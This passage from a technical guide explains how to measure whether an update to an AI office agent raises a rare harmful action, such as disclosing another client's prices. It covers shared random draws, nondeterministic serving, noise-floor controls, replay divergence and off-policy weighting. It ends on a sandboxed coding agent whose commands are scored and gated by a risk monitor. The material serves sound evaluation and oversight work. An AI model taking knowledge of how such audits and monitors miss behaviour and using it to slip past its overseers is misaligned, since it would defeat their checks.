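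If the agent trains on its own output, the seeds should also change each round. Liu and Han trained a small model on its own text over three rounds. The share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15% when every request used the same seed in every round, but only to 95% when the shared seed changed each round. Training makes the tokens picked by the random draw more likely, and repeating the same draw then favours them again.

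The collapse didn't happen when each request had its own seed, even if that seed was reused in every round. But a version trained on text generated with certain random numbers no longer gives a fair sample when it samples with those numbers again. The company can avoid this by not reusing the seeds from the original episodes.

### A test of shared draws on real models

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tests how much sharing random draws reduces the number of samples needed to compare models. It uses a structural causal model like Oberst and Sontag's, with a language model in place of the treatment policy. Replacing the language model while keeping the prompt and the hidden random input the same shows what the other model would have written.

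Shared draws help if they make the two models' scores on a given question rise and fall together. The paper proves that this happens in two simple cases. In the first, the model can give only two answers, each a single token, and the sampler meets the condition of counterfactual stability described earlier. In the second, the model can answer with any single token, only one token is correct, and the sampler uses Gumbel-max. The second proof also requires the two models to be similar enough, but gives no threshold. Neither case covers an agent that writes many sentences.

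The experiments used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, school maths problems from GSM8K and programming tasks from HumanEval, with ten seeds per question. The models included Llama models of three sizes, compressed copies of the largest, and models from the Qwen and Mistral families. With shared draws, comparing the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models on MMLU's college computer science questions took 40% fewer samples for the same precision. For very similar models, the reduction reached 75%.

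These savings are in addition to those from using the same questions for both models. But 75% is the best case, and sharing draws saved almost nothing for models that differed a lot. It saved at least 10% of the samples for about 40% of Qwen model pairs on the computer science questions, 61% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval. Two versions of one agent should be among the more similar pairs, though the agent's episodes are much longer than these answers.

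In the earlier office agent example, the company needed 4,700 pairs with a noise floor of 1%. If shared draws removed three quarters of that noise, it would need about 2,300. If they removed all of it, the company would still need 1,600, because the disagreements caused by the update would remain. Sharing draws therefore can't save 75% of the pairs in this example.

### When shared draws change a ranking

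Corvelo Benz and colleagues also warn that shared draws can change the ranking of three or more models when the ranking depends on wins. A model wins when a judge prefers its answer to another model's answer to the same question. The table shows their example, in which each question has one preferred answer and the percentages under it are each model's chance of giving that answer.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average | Win rate, separate draws | Win rate, shared draws |
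|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 100% | 70.0% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Second | 48% | 90% | 69.0% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| Third | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

The third model has the highest win rate with separate draws, and the first has the highest with shared draws. On the first question, the second and third models are almost equally good, but with separate draws the third beats the second in 26% of runs and loses in 24%, mostly through luck. With shared draws, the third model wins in 2% of runs and never loses.

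A similar change appeared when GPT-4o judged real answers to 500 user questions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first place with a lightly compressed copy of itself when the models used separate random draws, but ranked first alone when they shared the same draws.

The win rate changes because it depends on how the two models' answers combine on each question. But wins minus losses is 2 percentage points in both cases above, the difference between 50% and 48%. The expected difference in harm rates also stays the same under any coupling, because each rate depends on only one version. The company could rank a January, an April and a July version by harm rate, but it should not rank them by how often each one behaves better than another on the same episode.

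### Comparing probabilities without sampling

Sometimes the company can skip sampling, give both versions the same recorded state, and read off the probability of the harmful action. If the January version gives "attach the whole thread" a probability of 2.0% and the July version gives it 2.5%, the difference at that state is 0.5 points, unaffected by random word choice. Miller recommends using next-token probabilities this way to reduce variance. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that when there are only two possible answers, this method gives the exact average difference in scores on each question.

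The result still varies between states. If the differences between the versions average 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 2 points, the company needs about 130 recorded states for 80% power. If the update makes the harmful action certain at one state in 200 and changes nothing elsewhere, the company needs about 1,600 states, the same number as with perfectly matched draws. Reading probabilities removes the randomness within an episode, but it doesn't make rare changes easier to detect.

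This works best when the agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as replying without an attachment, attaching one message or attaching the thread. If an action takes several tokens, the company multiplies their probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. If the agent can write the same harmful action in several ways, the company adds up the probabilities of each version. Before doing these calculations, it has to apply the agent's usual sampling settings. Many samplers discard the least likely tokens, so an action that the model gives a 2% probability may never happen.

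The method fails for long free text, because an agent can disclose a client's prices in too many ways to list. The company then has to estimate the chance that an output sampled for a given request shows a certain behaviour, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls the "elicitation probability". The paper finds that this probability is small but non-zero for many requests, often below 1%.

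*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a partial solution, importance sampling. The researchers change the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful text more often. They sample from this unsafe copy, then weight each output by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. With 500 samples, they can estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful output about 95% of the time. The company could, in principle, weight the same outputs once for each version of its agent, but the method needs access to the model's internals.

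Many models write a long passage of reasoning before they act, and by the end of it the choice of action may be nearly certain. If the company gives the July version the January version's reasoning, it measures only how the July version acts after that reasoning. To measure what the July version would do by itself, the company has to sample that version's own reasoning many times and average the action probabilities that follow. This brings back most of the randomness the method was meant to remove.

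Closed interfaces can rule out both approaches. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that a provider could share the draws in its own internal tests, because it has the next-token probabilities. A customer who receives only finished text and can't control the sampler can't share the draws or compare the probabilities. If the office agent runs on such a model, the company can still match the episodes and the random events in the environment, but it will need more replays to average out the model's random choices.

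## Nondeterministic model serving and the same-version control

The same version of the office agent can answer the same input differently in two runs, even when both runs use the same seed or when the temperature is zero and the sampler always picks the most likely word. This variation comes from the server, the hardware and software that run the language model. If the company doesn't measure the variation, it may mistake it for an effect of the update.

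### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after every addition. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, so adding 0.4 twice still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The total therefore depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example where eight numbers that should add up to zero produce 102 slightly different totals when added in different orders.

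A language model calculates the score of each possible next word from a huge number of such sums. Thinking Machines Lab shows that multiplying the same two tables of numbers a thousand times on a graphics chip (GPU) gives exactly the same result every time, and that a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will also repeat its answers. The main cause of varying answers is therefore not the GPU's many parallel cores, which people often blame because they may finish in a different order each time.

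But a server processes several users' requests together in a batch to save time, and the number of requests in the batch keeps changing. When the batch is large, each core can add up whole sums. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then combines the parts. This changes the order of the additions, and so the rounding. The rounding therefore depends on the number of other requests, though not on their content, and the user can't see or control that number.

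The way the server divides up a long input can have the same effect. It may process the input in one piece or several, or reuse calculations it stored for an earlier request. This affects agents because every step sends the model the whole record so far, and the server may be able to reuse calculations for part of that record in one run but not the next.

### From a rounding error to a different reply

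Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

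At that point only 1.6% of pairs of replies differ. By the end, at least 92% do, because no reply makes up more than 7.8% of the total. A company that counted changed texts would find that almost every episode had changed, even without an update.

A single different token can have this effect because the model reads its own earlier words before choosing the next one. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again on a busy server. The two replies often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, though, most had almost no further run of matching tokens. (This comparison goes position by position, so a reply with one extra word would count as different from there on even if its meaning was the same.)

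For an agent, the changed words may be part of an action. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer support agent that might ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account in another and recommend escalation in a third.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary when the same set-up is run repeatedly. They gave four models ten exam questions, each in a batch with other questions, and ran every set-up 50 times. They compared the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens at each position, up to the first token that differed. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across the 50 runs, while around 1% varied by as much as five percentage points.

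Most of the stable probabilities belonged to tokens that had almost no chance anyway. The variation was concentrated in tokens with probabilities between about 10% and 90%, where the model had more than one serious candidate. Rounding disturbs the scores of likely and unlikely tokens by similar amounts, but the conversion from scores to probabilities changes the effect. With only two candidates, a small change ε in the gap between their scores changes the probability p of the first by about

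p(1 − p)ε

This is 0.25ε when p is 50% and about 0.01ε when p is 1%, so a close decision is about 25 times more sensitive than a nearly settled one.

The variation grew as Fu and colleagues increased the batch size from 2 to 16. It was similar for all four models and all four types of chip, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei. Every test used a single chip, so a large model spread over several chips could vary more.

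These shifts also weaken the shared random draws described in the previous section. Suppose, for illustration, that rounding moves 0.01% of the probability at an average token. Even with the same Gumbel numbers, two runs of the same version would pick a different token about once every 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. In 10,000-token episodes, more than 60% of pairs would then differ in their text, though only a few of those differences would affect whether the agent disclosed something.

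### Deterministic serving and its cost

The direct remedy is to make the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This requires new *kernels*, the small programs that carry out calculations on a GPU, that are *batch-invariant*, meaning they give a request the same result in any batch. When Thinking Machines Lab used these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman in its test were identical.

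Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they don't use shortcuts tailored to each batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the usual version of vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster deterministic version for SGLang, another open-source program for running language models. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of one test, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode took about 34% longer on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

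A deterministic mode that applies to the whole server also slows down requests that don't need it. Gond and colleagues measured this with SGLang, which generated 931 tokens per second when serving 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

With LLM-42, the server generates tokens in the normal, fast way and then checks them. The check feeds the new tokens back through the same model in blocks of a fixed size, so the additions happen in the same order each time. If the check produces the same tokens, the server releases them. If not, it keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next one from the check, and generates the rest again. It also replaces the stored calculations with those from the check, since small errors in them could affect later tokens.

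LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second when one of 11 requests had to be deterministic. The system works because mismatches are rare. The server had to redo about 7% of its tokens with blocks of 32 tokens and 46% with blocks of 256, so LLM-42 checks short stretches from several requests together. Even when every request had to be deterministic, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of the offline tests, where it was 6% slower. Those tests used a single model with 8 billion parameters, so the results may differ for the much larger models behind many agents.

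Deterministic modes have improved since 2025 but still need checking. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its mode is still in beta but now runs on a range of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. An earlier version of the page listed an NVIDIA H100 or newer as a requirement. The tested models include some as large as DeepSeek-V3. In SGLang, the options depend on the attention kernel, the code that computes how each token draws on earlier ones. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the commonly used FlashInfer kernel can't reuse stored calculations in this mode. This would be a serious disadvantage for an agent, because the server would have to reprocess the whole record at every step.

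*Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) reports that students tested vLLM's initial code for the feature on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant. They did not test the model that vLLM's developers had used. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a later fault in which two vLLM set-ups that should have produced identical text sometimes differed on one type of GPU but not on others. The company should therefore test the feature on its own model and hardware by sending the same request alone and in batches of several sizes.

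Customers of a commercial model usually can't choose the kernels. According to 2024 documentation cited in *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI lets customers set a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" outputs. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed fixes the sampler's random numbers but usually can't remove the effects of batching in a service that someone else runs. OpenAI also returns a "system fingerprint" to help customers track changes on its side. Customers should save the fingerprint with each run and repeat both runs of a pair if their fingerprints differ.

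### The case against strict determinism

Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic output is the wrong goal, because a language model represents a range of possible replies and one fixed reply hides the rest. They distinguish between getting identical text every time and "distributional reproducibility", which means getting each kind of reply with the same frequency whenever the test is repeated. In their view, tests that look at one deterministic reply per prompt underestimate rare but dangerous behaviour.

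They are right about temperature zero for a company measuring a harm rate, because it can hide a small rise in harm, as in the earlier salary example. It can also exaggerate a change. If the agent's next word has a 41% probability of being "message" and a 40% probability of being "thread", and the update swaps the two figures, then at temperature zero the agent goes from never attaching the thread to always attaching it, although the probability of "thread" rose by only one percentage point.

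This argument is much weaker against batch-invariant kernels. SGLang's deterministic mode works at any temperature, using Gumbel noise calculated from a seed. The company can run an episode with 100 different seeds to see the range of behaviour, and still repeat any of those runs exactly. The mistake would be to run each episode with a single seed and treat the result as the version's only possible behaviour.

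### How to run the control

The *same-version control* measures the noise floor η by replaying one version twice under the test conditions. Both versions need their own control, because an update can make an agent less predictable as well as more harmful. For the office agent, the procedure is:

1. Take a random sample of the test episodes and prepare them exactly as for the main comparison, with the same rules for seeds, tools and chance events.
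2. Run the January version twice and the July version twice on each episode. Start every run from a fresh copy of the mailbox and the agent's memory, and turn off any cache that returns finished replies.
3. Put the four runs in random order on the same servers. If all the January runs took place at night and all the July runs during the day, the server load would differ between the versions, and a software update in between would affect only one of them.
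4. Have the same grader label all four runs without knowing which version produced them.
5. For each version, calculate the share of episodes on which one run is harmful and the other is not.

The company can average the control's additional runs into its main result. A small control gives only a rough estimate of how often episodes disagree. If five of 500 episodes disagree, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The main test would need about 2,500 pairs at the low end of that interval and about 8,800 at the high end.

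If the server is deterministic and both runs of the same version have the same seed and chance events, the runs are identical and the measured noise floor is zero. Disagreements between January and July can still be unimportant, because their notes differ, and even an irrelevant difference in the notes can shift the probabilities enough to change a word and alter the rest of the run. To measure this effect, the company can compare the January version with a copy that has a harmless edit, such as an extra blank line in its notes.

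### Reading the number of changed episodes

Suppose the company runs 4,700 pairs and the January and July versions disagree on 70 of them. With a noise floor of 1%, two runs of the January version would disagree on about 47, so the 70 disagreements don't show that the update changed the outcome of 70 episodes.

The direction of the disagreements is more informative. The control's 47 disagreements should split about evenly between its two runs. Of the 70 disagreements between versions, only the July version should be harmful in about 47, and only the January version in about 23. The difference of 24 is the estimated effect, about half a percentage point.

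The excess over the noise floor has a meaning of its own. Let p and q be the January and July versions' risks on an episode. If all the runs use independent random draws, the versions disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and each version disagrees with itself with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Let D be the share of January–July pairs that disagree. Subtracting the average of the two noise floors leaves

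D − (η_January + η_July)/2 = average of (p − q)²

If the update makes one episode in 200 go from always safe to always harmful, the excess is 0.5%. If it instead raises the risk of harm by half a percentage point on every episode, the excess is only 0.0025%, which no realistic test could detect. The harm rate rises by half a percentage point in both cases, but a company that only counted changed episodes would miss the second kind of update.

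In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) asked models to find the step at which another agent's task went wrong. When they reworded the instructions to GPT-6 Luna, it chose a different step on 29% of 62 tasks. Two runs of the same model with the original instructions chose different steps on 26% of the tasks. Because of this noise floor, the 29% figure alone would overstate the effect of the wording.

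### How the noise floor changes the number of pairs

The table applies the earlier sample-size formula to the rise from 2.0% to 2.5%, assuming that the update only adds disclosures.

| Noise floor | Pairs needed | Replays | Share of disagreements due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,600 | 3,100 | 0% |
| 0.5% | 3,100 | 6,300 | 50% |
| 1% | 4,700 | 9,400 | 67% |
| 2% | 7,800 | 15,700 | 80% |
| 3% | 11,000 | 22,000 | 86% |

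Each additional percentage point of noise adds about 6,300 replays. At 3% noise, pairing reduces the number of episodes by only a fifth compared with separate samples, which would take about 13,800 per version.

These figures can also be used to work out when a deterministic server is worth the extra time. If each run takes 34% longer, the server has to lower the noise floor from 1% to about 0.6% to make up for the delay. That will happen only if much of the noise comes from nondeterministic serving. If most of it comes from a simulated colleague whose answers vary, the company should reduce that variation first.

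### Why different hardware or precision can bias the result

Changes in batch size affect both versions in the same way if the company mixes their runs on the same servers. A lasting difference between the servers, such as *quantisation* (storing a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory), is more serious. If the company tests the January version at full precision and the July version in quantised form, the measured effect includes any effect of quantisation on the agent.

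If quantisation alone raised the harm rate by 0.3 percentage points, the company would measure a rise of 0.8 points instead of 0.5. The same-version control wouldn't reveal this error, because both January runs have full precision and both July runs are quantised. The company can find it by also running the January version in quantised form. If users do get a quantised July version, the company can report the total change, but it should state how much comes from quantisation and how much from what the agent learned.

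Different types of GPU can cause a similar problem. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same calculation may give different results on different GPUs, even though each result is repeatable. When two words are nearly tied, the model could always choose "message" on one GPU and "thread" on the other. Repeating the episode wouldn't average this out. Such differences may cancel over thousands of episodes, but this isn't guaranteed. Fu and colleagues found about the same amount of variation on all four chips, which isn't evidence that the chips agree on average.

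### The paired placebo in ReplayRCA

ReplayRCA uses the same kind of control to test repairs. Its agents work in a simulated online shop, where they issue refunds, adjust stock and send emails. When an agent fails a task, another model picks one step and proposes a different action. Five times, the software forks the run just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent finish the task. It does the same with the agent's original action as a placebo. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the placebo.

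In one task, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries, and the agent failed because it didn't send the customer a correct email. Seven models that replaced the email at step 43 each got five successes out of five, compared with one out of five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42 and got no successes, while the placebo at that step got three out of five. The change may have made things worse, but five runs are too few to be sure. Because the placebo's success rate varied with the starting step, Canale and Soulis always start it at the same step as the repair.

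They also replayed the original action at a random step of each of the 62 failed tasks. The agent succeeded in 27.7% of these runs without any repair. Without this placebo, those successes would have been credited to whichever model had suggested a change.

Comparing those runs with the placebo gave a difference of −0.6 points, near zero as expected, but the confidence interval, about −2 to 0, is suspiciously narrow. Only three tasks succeeded all five times, so for 27.7% of the runs to succeed, at least 18 tasks must have had mixed results. Two new sets of five runs should have given different success counts on most of those tasks, but the interval allows for differences on only about five. This could be because the software, which stores its runs for later use, counted some of the same runs on both sides. A company that made this mistake in a same-version control would find almost no noise,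 however unpredictable its agent was.

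## After the first different action

Suppose the January and July versions both search the mailbox for the supplier's late order and find the right thread. The January version then opens the latest message, and the July version opens the whole thread. This step is the *divergence point*, the first at which two runs of the same episode take different actions. After that, the two versions read different text and face different choices.

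### Why the log stops being evidence

Every tool reply in a log answers a particular action. As long as the July version makes the same calls as the January version, the recorded replies are right for both, because the same search of the same mailbox returns the same results. After the divergence point, they are no longer right for the July version. The next entry in the January log is the text of the latest message, which the July version didn't request. If the tester gives it that text anyway, the July version doesn't see the other client's prices further down the thread and sends a safe reply. The replay then shows no disclosure in an episode where the July version might have disclosed the prices.

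Differences in wording matter less. If the two versions explain their plans differently but make the same tool call, the recorded reply is still valid, provided the tester keeps the July version's own words in its record. A difference in the last action is also easy to handle, because nothing comes after it. If the versions differ only in the text of the final email, the company can grade both emails.

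If both versions run live from the start, taking different actions doesn't bias the comparison, because each version gets the consequences of its own actions. But after the first different action, the randomness they share mostly stops cancelling out of the difference between their results.

### How quickly two runs part

If two runs part with probability h at each step, the share still together after k steps is (1 − h)^k.

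| Chance of parting at each step | Together after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |

This affects the number of episodes the company needs. Suppose the noise floor is 2% with separate random draws, and that sharing the draws removes all of this noise until the runs diverge and none afterwards. If disclosures happen around step 50 and the runs have a 2% chance of diverging at each step, 64% of the noise remains. The company then needs about 5,600 pairs to detect the rise from 2.0% to 2.5%. It would need 1,600 if the runs never diverged and 7,800 if they used separate draws throughout.

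Runs of real agents don't diverge at a constant rate. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that 60% of first divergences between repeated runs of tool-calling agents came within the first two steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers ten runs of each of 100 tasks with four models. Pairs of Llama runs agreed 38% of the time at the first step and 13% at the third, while pairs of Claude runs still agreed 74% of the time at the second. The first search query largely determined the rest of the run. Always picking the most likely token delays divergence but doesn't prevent it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), this moved the median position of the first different token from 5 to 56 for one coding agent, which is still only a sentence or two.

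Episodes also differ in how likely their pairs are to diverge. If half the pairs never diverge and the other half diverge with probability 4% per step, the average probability at the first step is 2%, as in the last row of the table, but 56% of pairs have not diverged after 50 steps. The company should therefore measure this share directly and not extrapolate from the first few steps.

### The Replay Gap study

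Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how much of a log remains usable after a different model takes over. The study looked at routers, which save money by sending each step of a task to the cheapest model that can handle it. Developers often test routers on logs by looking up what another model did on the same task. This method assumes that the rest of the run would have gone the same way after the switch.

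The agents had to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark by running commands. One used a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and the other used one with 14 billion, both at temperature zero with at most 50 steps. Gonuguntla let one model work to the end of a task, then forked the run at 30% and at 70% of its length. At each fork, the software opened a fresh copy of the environment, repeated the recorded commands up to that step, and gave the continuing model the recorded messages. All but one of 11,702 repeated commands returned the same exit code as in the original run, so faulty restoration can't explain much of what follows.

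At every fork, the other model continued in one branch and the original model in a control branch. Six rounds of 30 tasks, three starting with each model, produced 717 scored branches. The table shows how many branches diverged from the original run and what share of the original run's remaining steps came before the divergence. Only those steps would still be valid in a replay.

| Original model | Fork | Diverged, same model | Diverged, other model | Steps still valid, same model | Steps still valid, other model |
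|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30% | 95.5% | 100% | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| 4 billion | 70% | 90.1% | 98.9% | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| 14 billion | 30% | 53.3% | 97.8% | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 85.8% | 39.4% |

At the early fork, the new model's first action was different in 74% of branches when the larger model took over and in 77% when the smaller one did. The control figures were 35% and 6%. Later forks left more of the log valid, probably in part because both branches inherited nearly finished work.

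The noise floor for actions can vary widely. With the smaller model, more than 90% of control branches diverged although nothing had changed, compared with about half for the larger one. The server ran the two models in different compressed number formats, and Gonuguntla attributes the difference in divergence to this (the previous section describes how serving causes such noise). But the models also differed in size, so the experiment can't fully separate the two possible causes.

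A different action may not change the result. Gonuguntla saw five results change, all after a switch of model and none in the 359 control branches. Three went from failure to success after a switch to the larger model, and two went from success to failure after a switch to the smaller one. Chance could explain this split, since five changes would all fall in the same group about 6% of the time. The five also came from only three tasks, and three tasks would all fall in the same group 25% of the time. The agents solved only 0% to 3% of the tasks in their original runs, so few successes could have turned into failures.

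The same low success rate made the log-based method look better than it was. When Gonuguntla predicted each switch's result from the new model's own log of the task, the prediction was right in 97% to 100% of cases. But the method predicted failure for all three switches that succeeded and success for two that failed, so always predicting failure would have been more accurate. A company with a 2% harm rate faces the same problem, since a method that never predicts a disclosure is right 98% of the time.

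These figures don't transfer directly to the office agent, because Gonuguntla switched between different models, while the January and July versions use the same model with different notes. Their actions should diverge less often than those of the switched models, and probably more often than those of two runs of one version. But if the agent is as noisy as the smaller model, even the divergence rate between two runs of one version would invalidate most of a long log.

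*The Replay Gap* shows how soon runs diverge, but not how far apart they are afterwards. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) give some figures on this for agents on live websites in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They removed an agent's first action from its list of options, then ran the agent again. One step later, the two runs' actions matched in only 28% of pairs, and about half of the distinct words on the two pages appeared on both. Over the next two steps, actions matched in 22% and 27% of pairs, and the pages became slightly more alike. Because the experiment forced every pair to diverge at the first step, it doesn't measure how often two versions would diverge on their own.

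### Scoring new actions in old situations

A company might try to avoid the problem by never letting the July version continue from its own actions. At each step of the January log, the company asks the July version for one action, scores it, and moves on to the next recorded step. This is next-step replay applied to the whole log. The situations are always valid, but they are ones the January version reached, and the July version might not have reached them.

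The *performance-difference lemma*, a result from reinforcement learning, shows what this leaves out. Imagine a relay in which the July version takes the first few steps and the January version finishes. With no July steps, the relay has January's harm rate. If the July version takes every step, it has July's. Moving the handover one step later changes the harm rate by a small amount, and all these changes add up to the total effect:

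δ = Σ_t E[R(s_t, July's action) − R(s_t, January's action)]

s_t is a situation that the July version reaches at step t, and E means the average over such situations. R(s, a) is the probability of a disclosure if the agent takes action a in situation s and the January version chooses every later action. The formula is exact when the situations come from July's runs. Taking them from the January log gives a first-order estimate, which is accurate when the update is small enough.

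Suppose the January version opens the whole thread in 10% of episodes and then attaches it to its reply in 20% of those, so its harm rate is 2%. The table compares a small and a large update that each raise both the opening rate and the attachment rate.

| | Small update | Large update |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the thread | 11% | 20% |
| Attaches it once open | 22% | 40% |
| True rise in harm | 0.42 points | 6.0 points |
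| First-order estimate from January's situations | 0.40 points | 4.0 points |
| Rise if the company scores only the attachment step | 0.20 points | 2.0 points |

The first-order estimate adds the effect of opening more threads to the effect of attaching open threads more often. It leaves out the episodes in which the July version opens a thread that the January version would not have opened, then attaches it because of its new habit. These episodes account for little of the rise for the small update, but a third of it for the large one.

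The last row shows a more common mistake. Opening a thread isn't a disclosure, so a grader that scores one action at a time gives it no weight. To get the first-order estimate, the company has to run episodes to the end and measure how often the January version goes on to disclose something after each action.

The missing part can be larger in longer episodes. If the total variation distance between the two versions' action probabilities is at most ε in every situation, the first-order estimate over T steps can be wrong by at most ε²T(T − 1). With 50 steps and a difference of 0.1%, this bound is about 0.25 percentage points, half the size of the office agent's effect. With a difference of 1%, it is about 25 percentage points. These are worst cases, but the company would need other evidence to rule them out.

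### Why reweighting the log breaks down

In reinforcement learning, off-policy evaluation means judging a new agent from an old agent's records. The basic difficulty, according to *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), is that the old episodes aren't a representative sample of what the new agent would do, so a plain average over them is severely biased.

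Importance weighting corrects this bias in principle. It gives more weight to episodes that the July version would be more likely to produce, and less to the others. For each step, the company divides the July version's probability of the recorded action by the January version's. It then multiplies these ratios together to get the episode's weight. An action with a probability of 50% for January and 60% for July contributes a ratio of 1.2. On average, the weighted harm rate in January's episodes equals July's harm rate, and the company doesn't need any new runs to calculate it.

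The trouble is that a few episodes can end up with nearly all the weight. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, measures this with the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each episode. If all the weights are equal, this is the number of episodes. If one episode has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1.

Suppose the agent chooses between two equally likely actions at every step, and the update shifts some probability from one to the other. The table shows roughly how many of 10,000 episodes effectively remain.

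| Probabilities after the update | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 52% and 48% | 9,200 | 7,300 |
| 55% and 45% | 6,100 | 1,400 |
| 60% and 40% | 1,400 | 4 |

So importance weighting can work when an update changes everything very slightly. An agent's new notes are more likely to change a few situations a lot. If a note raises the probability of one action from 1% to 90%, episodes with that action get a weight of 90, and this single step reduces the effective sample size of 10,000 episodes to about 120. Each step may also contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own ratio, and *Stable Asynchrony* points out that small shifts at each token can have a large effect on the product of these ratios.

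*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this exponential growth with episode length the "curse of horizon". Weighting has this problem even when the log contains enough information to judge any agent accurately. A moderately large log of completely random actions can contain that much information. But if the new agent always makes the same choice in a given situation, every episode in which a random action differs from that choice gets a weight of zero. With two actions per step, only one random episode in 1,024 would match that agent for ten steps.

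Weighting also fails completely if the July version does something the January version never does, because there are no January episodes of it to weight. Gonuguntla expects this to be common for language models, because one model gives almost no probability to most of the exact texts another would write. Limiting the model to a short list of actions reduces the problem. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) restrict a medical language model to 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses, so they can calculate the exact probability of each one. They still warn that a few patients' records can receive most of the weight over a whole hospital stay.

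Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call the situations that the new agent often visits but the log rarely covers "audit blind spots". More logs from the old agent may never fill them, so they add a limited number of live trials aimed at those situations. They compare how often each situation and action occurs for the new agent, d, with how often it occurs in the combined data, q, and choose trials that minimise

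Σ d²/q

This sum is 1 when the data match the new agent perfectly, and their limit on the estimation error grows in proportion to it. Suppose the July version spends 10% of its steps with a whole thread open, while the January log has only 1% of such steps. The sum is then 1.82. If the company adds trials that make up a tenth of the data and spend half their steps in open threads, it falls to 1.03. (A trial can't spend all its steps there, because it has to find the thread first.)

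Li and colleagues weight by how often situations occur, which avoids the long product of ratios. But this requires situations to recur, and the full text an agent has read almost never repeats exactly. The company would have to group texts into types such as "whole thread open" and hope that the differences within each type don't matter. Li and colleagues tested the method on a grid world, a simulated moon lander and recorded road traffic, where the probe trials improved the estimates, but they did not test it on language model agents.

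### Forking the episodes that part

The most direct remedy is to use the log only while it is valid and run the rest of the episode live. The company first runs the January version on every episode in its replay set-up and logs each step. The July version then works through the same episode with its own notes and reasoning, and the software answers its tool calls from the log as long as they match the logged calls. If they match to the end, both versions did the same thing and the pair contributes a difference of zero.

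If the July version makes a different call, the company forks the episode there, restores the mailbox and the other tools to their state at that step, and lets the July version finish live. The July version has then chosen every action in its run and received a valid reply to each one, so the result needs no weights and doesn't depend on the first-order approximation. If a disclosure happened before the fork, both versions made it, so the pair's outcome is known without a live run. The company should record the step at which each disclosure occurred, not just whether one did.

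The company can't know in advance when the July version will first choose an action that differs from the recorded one, so it has to save the state at every step or rebuild it by repeating the recorded actions, as Gonuguntla did. The restored state has to include the position of any random number generator (see the section on luck in the environment).

### What the agent-risk experiments found

In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out the theory of this method for organisations that want to change an agent they already use. Their main example is a coding agent in a sandbox. A second model scores each command for risk, and the proposed change is a gate that refuses commands above a certain score. A command counts as harmful if it breaks the sandbox's rules, for example by accessing the network.

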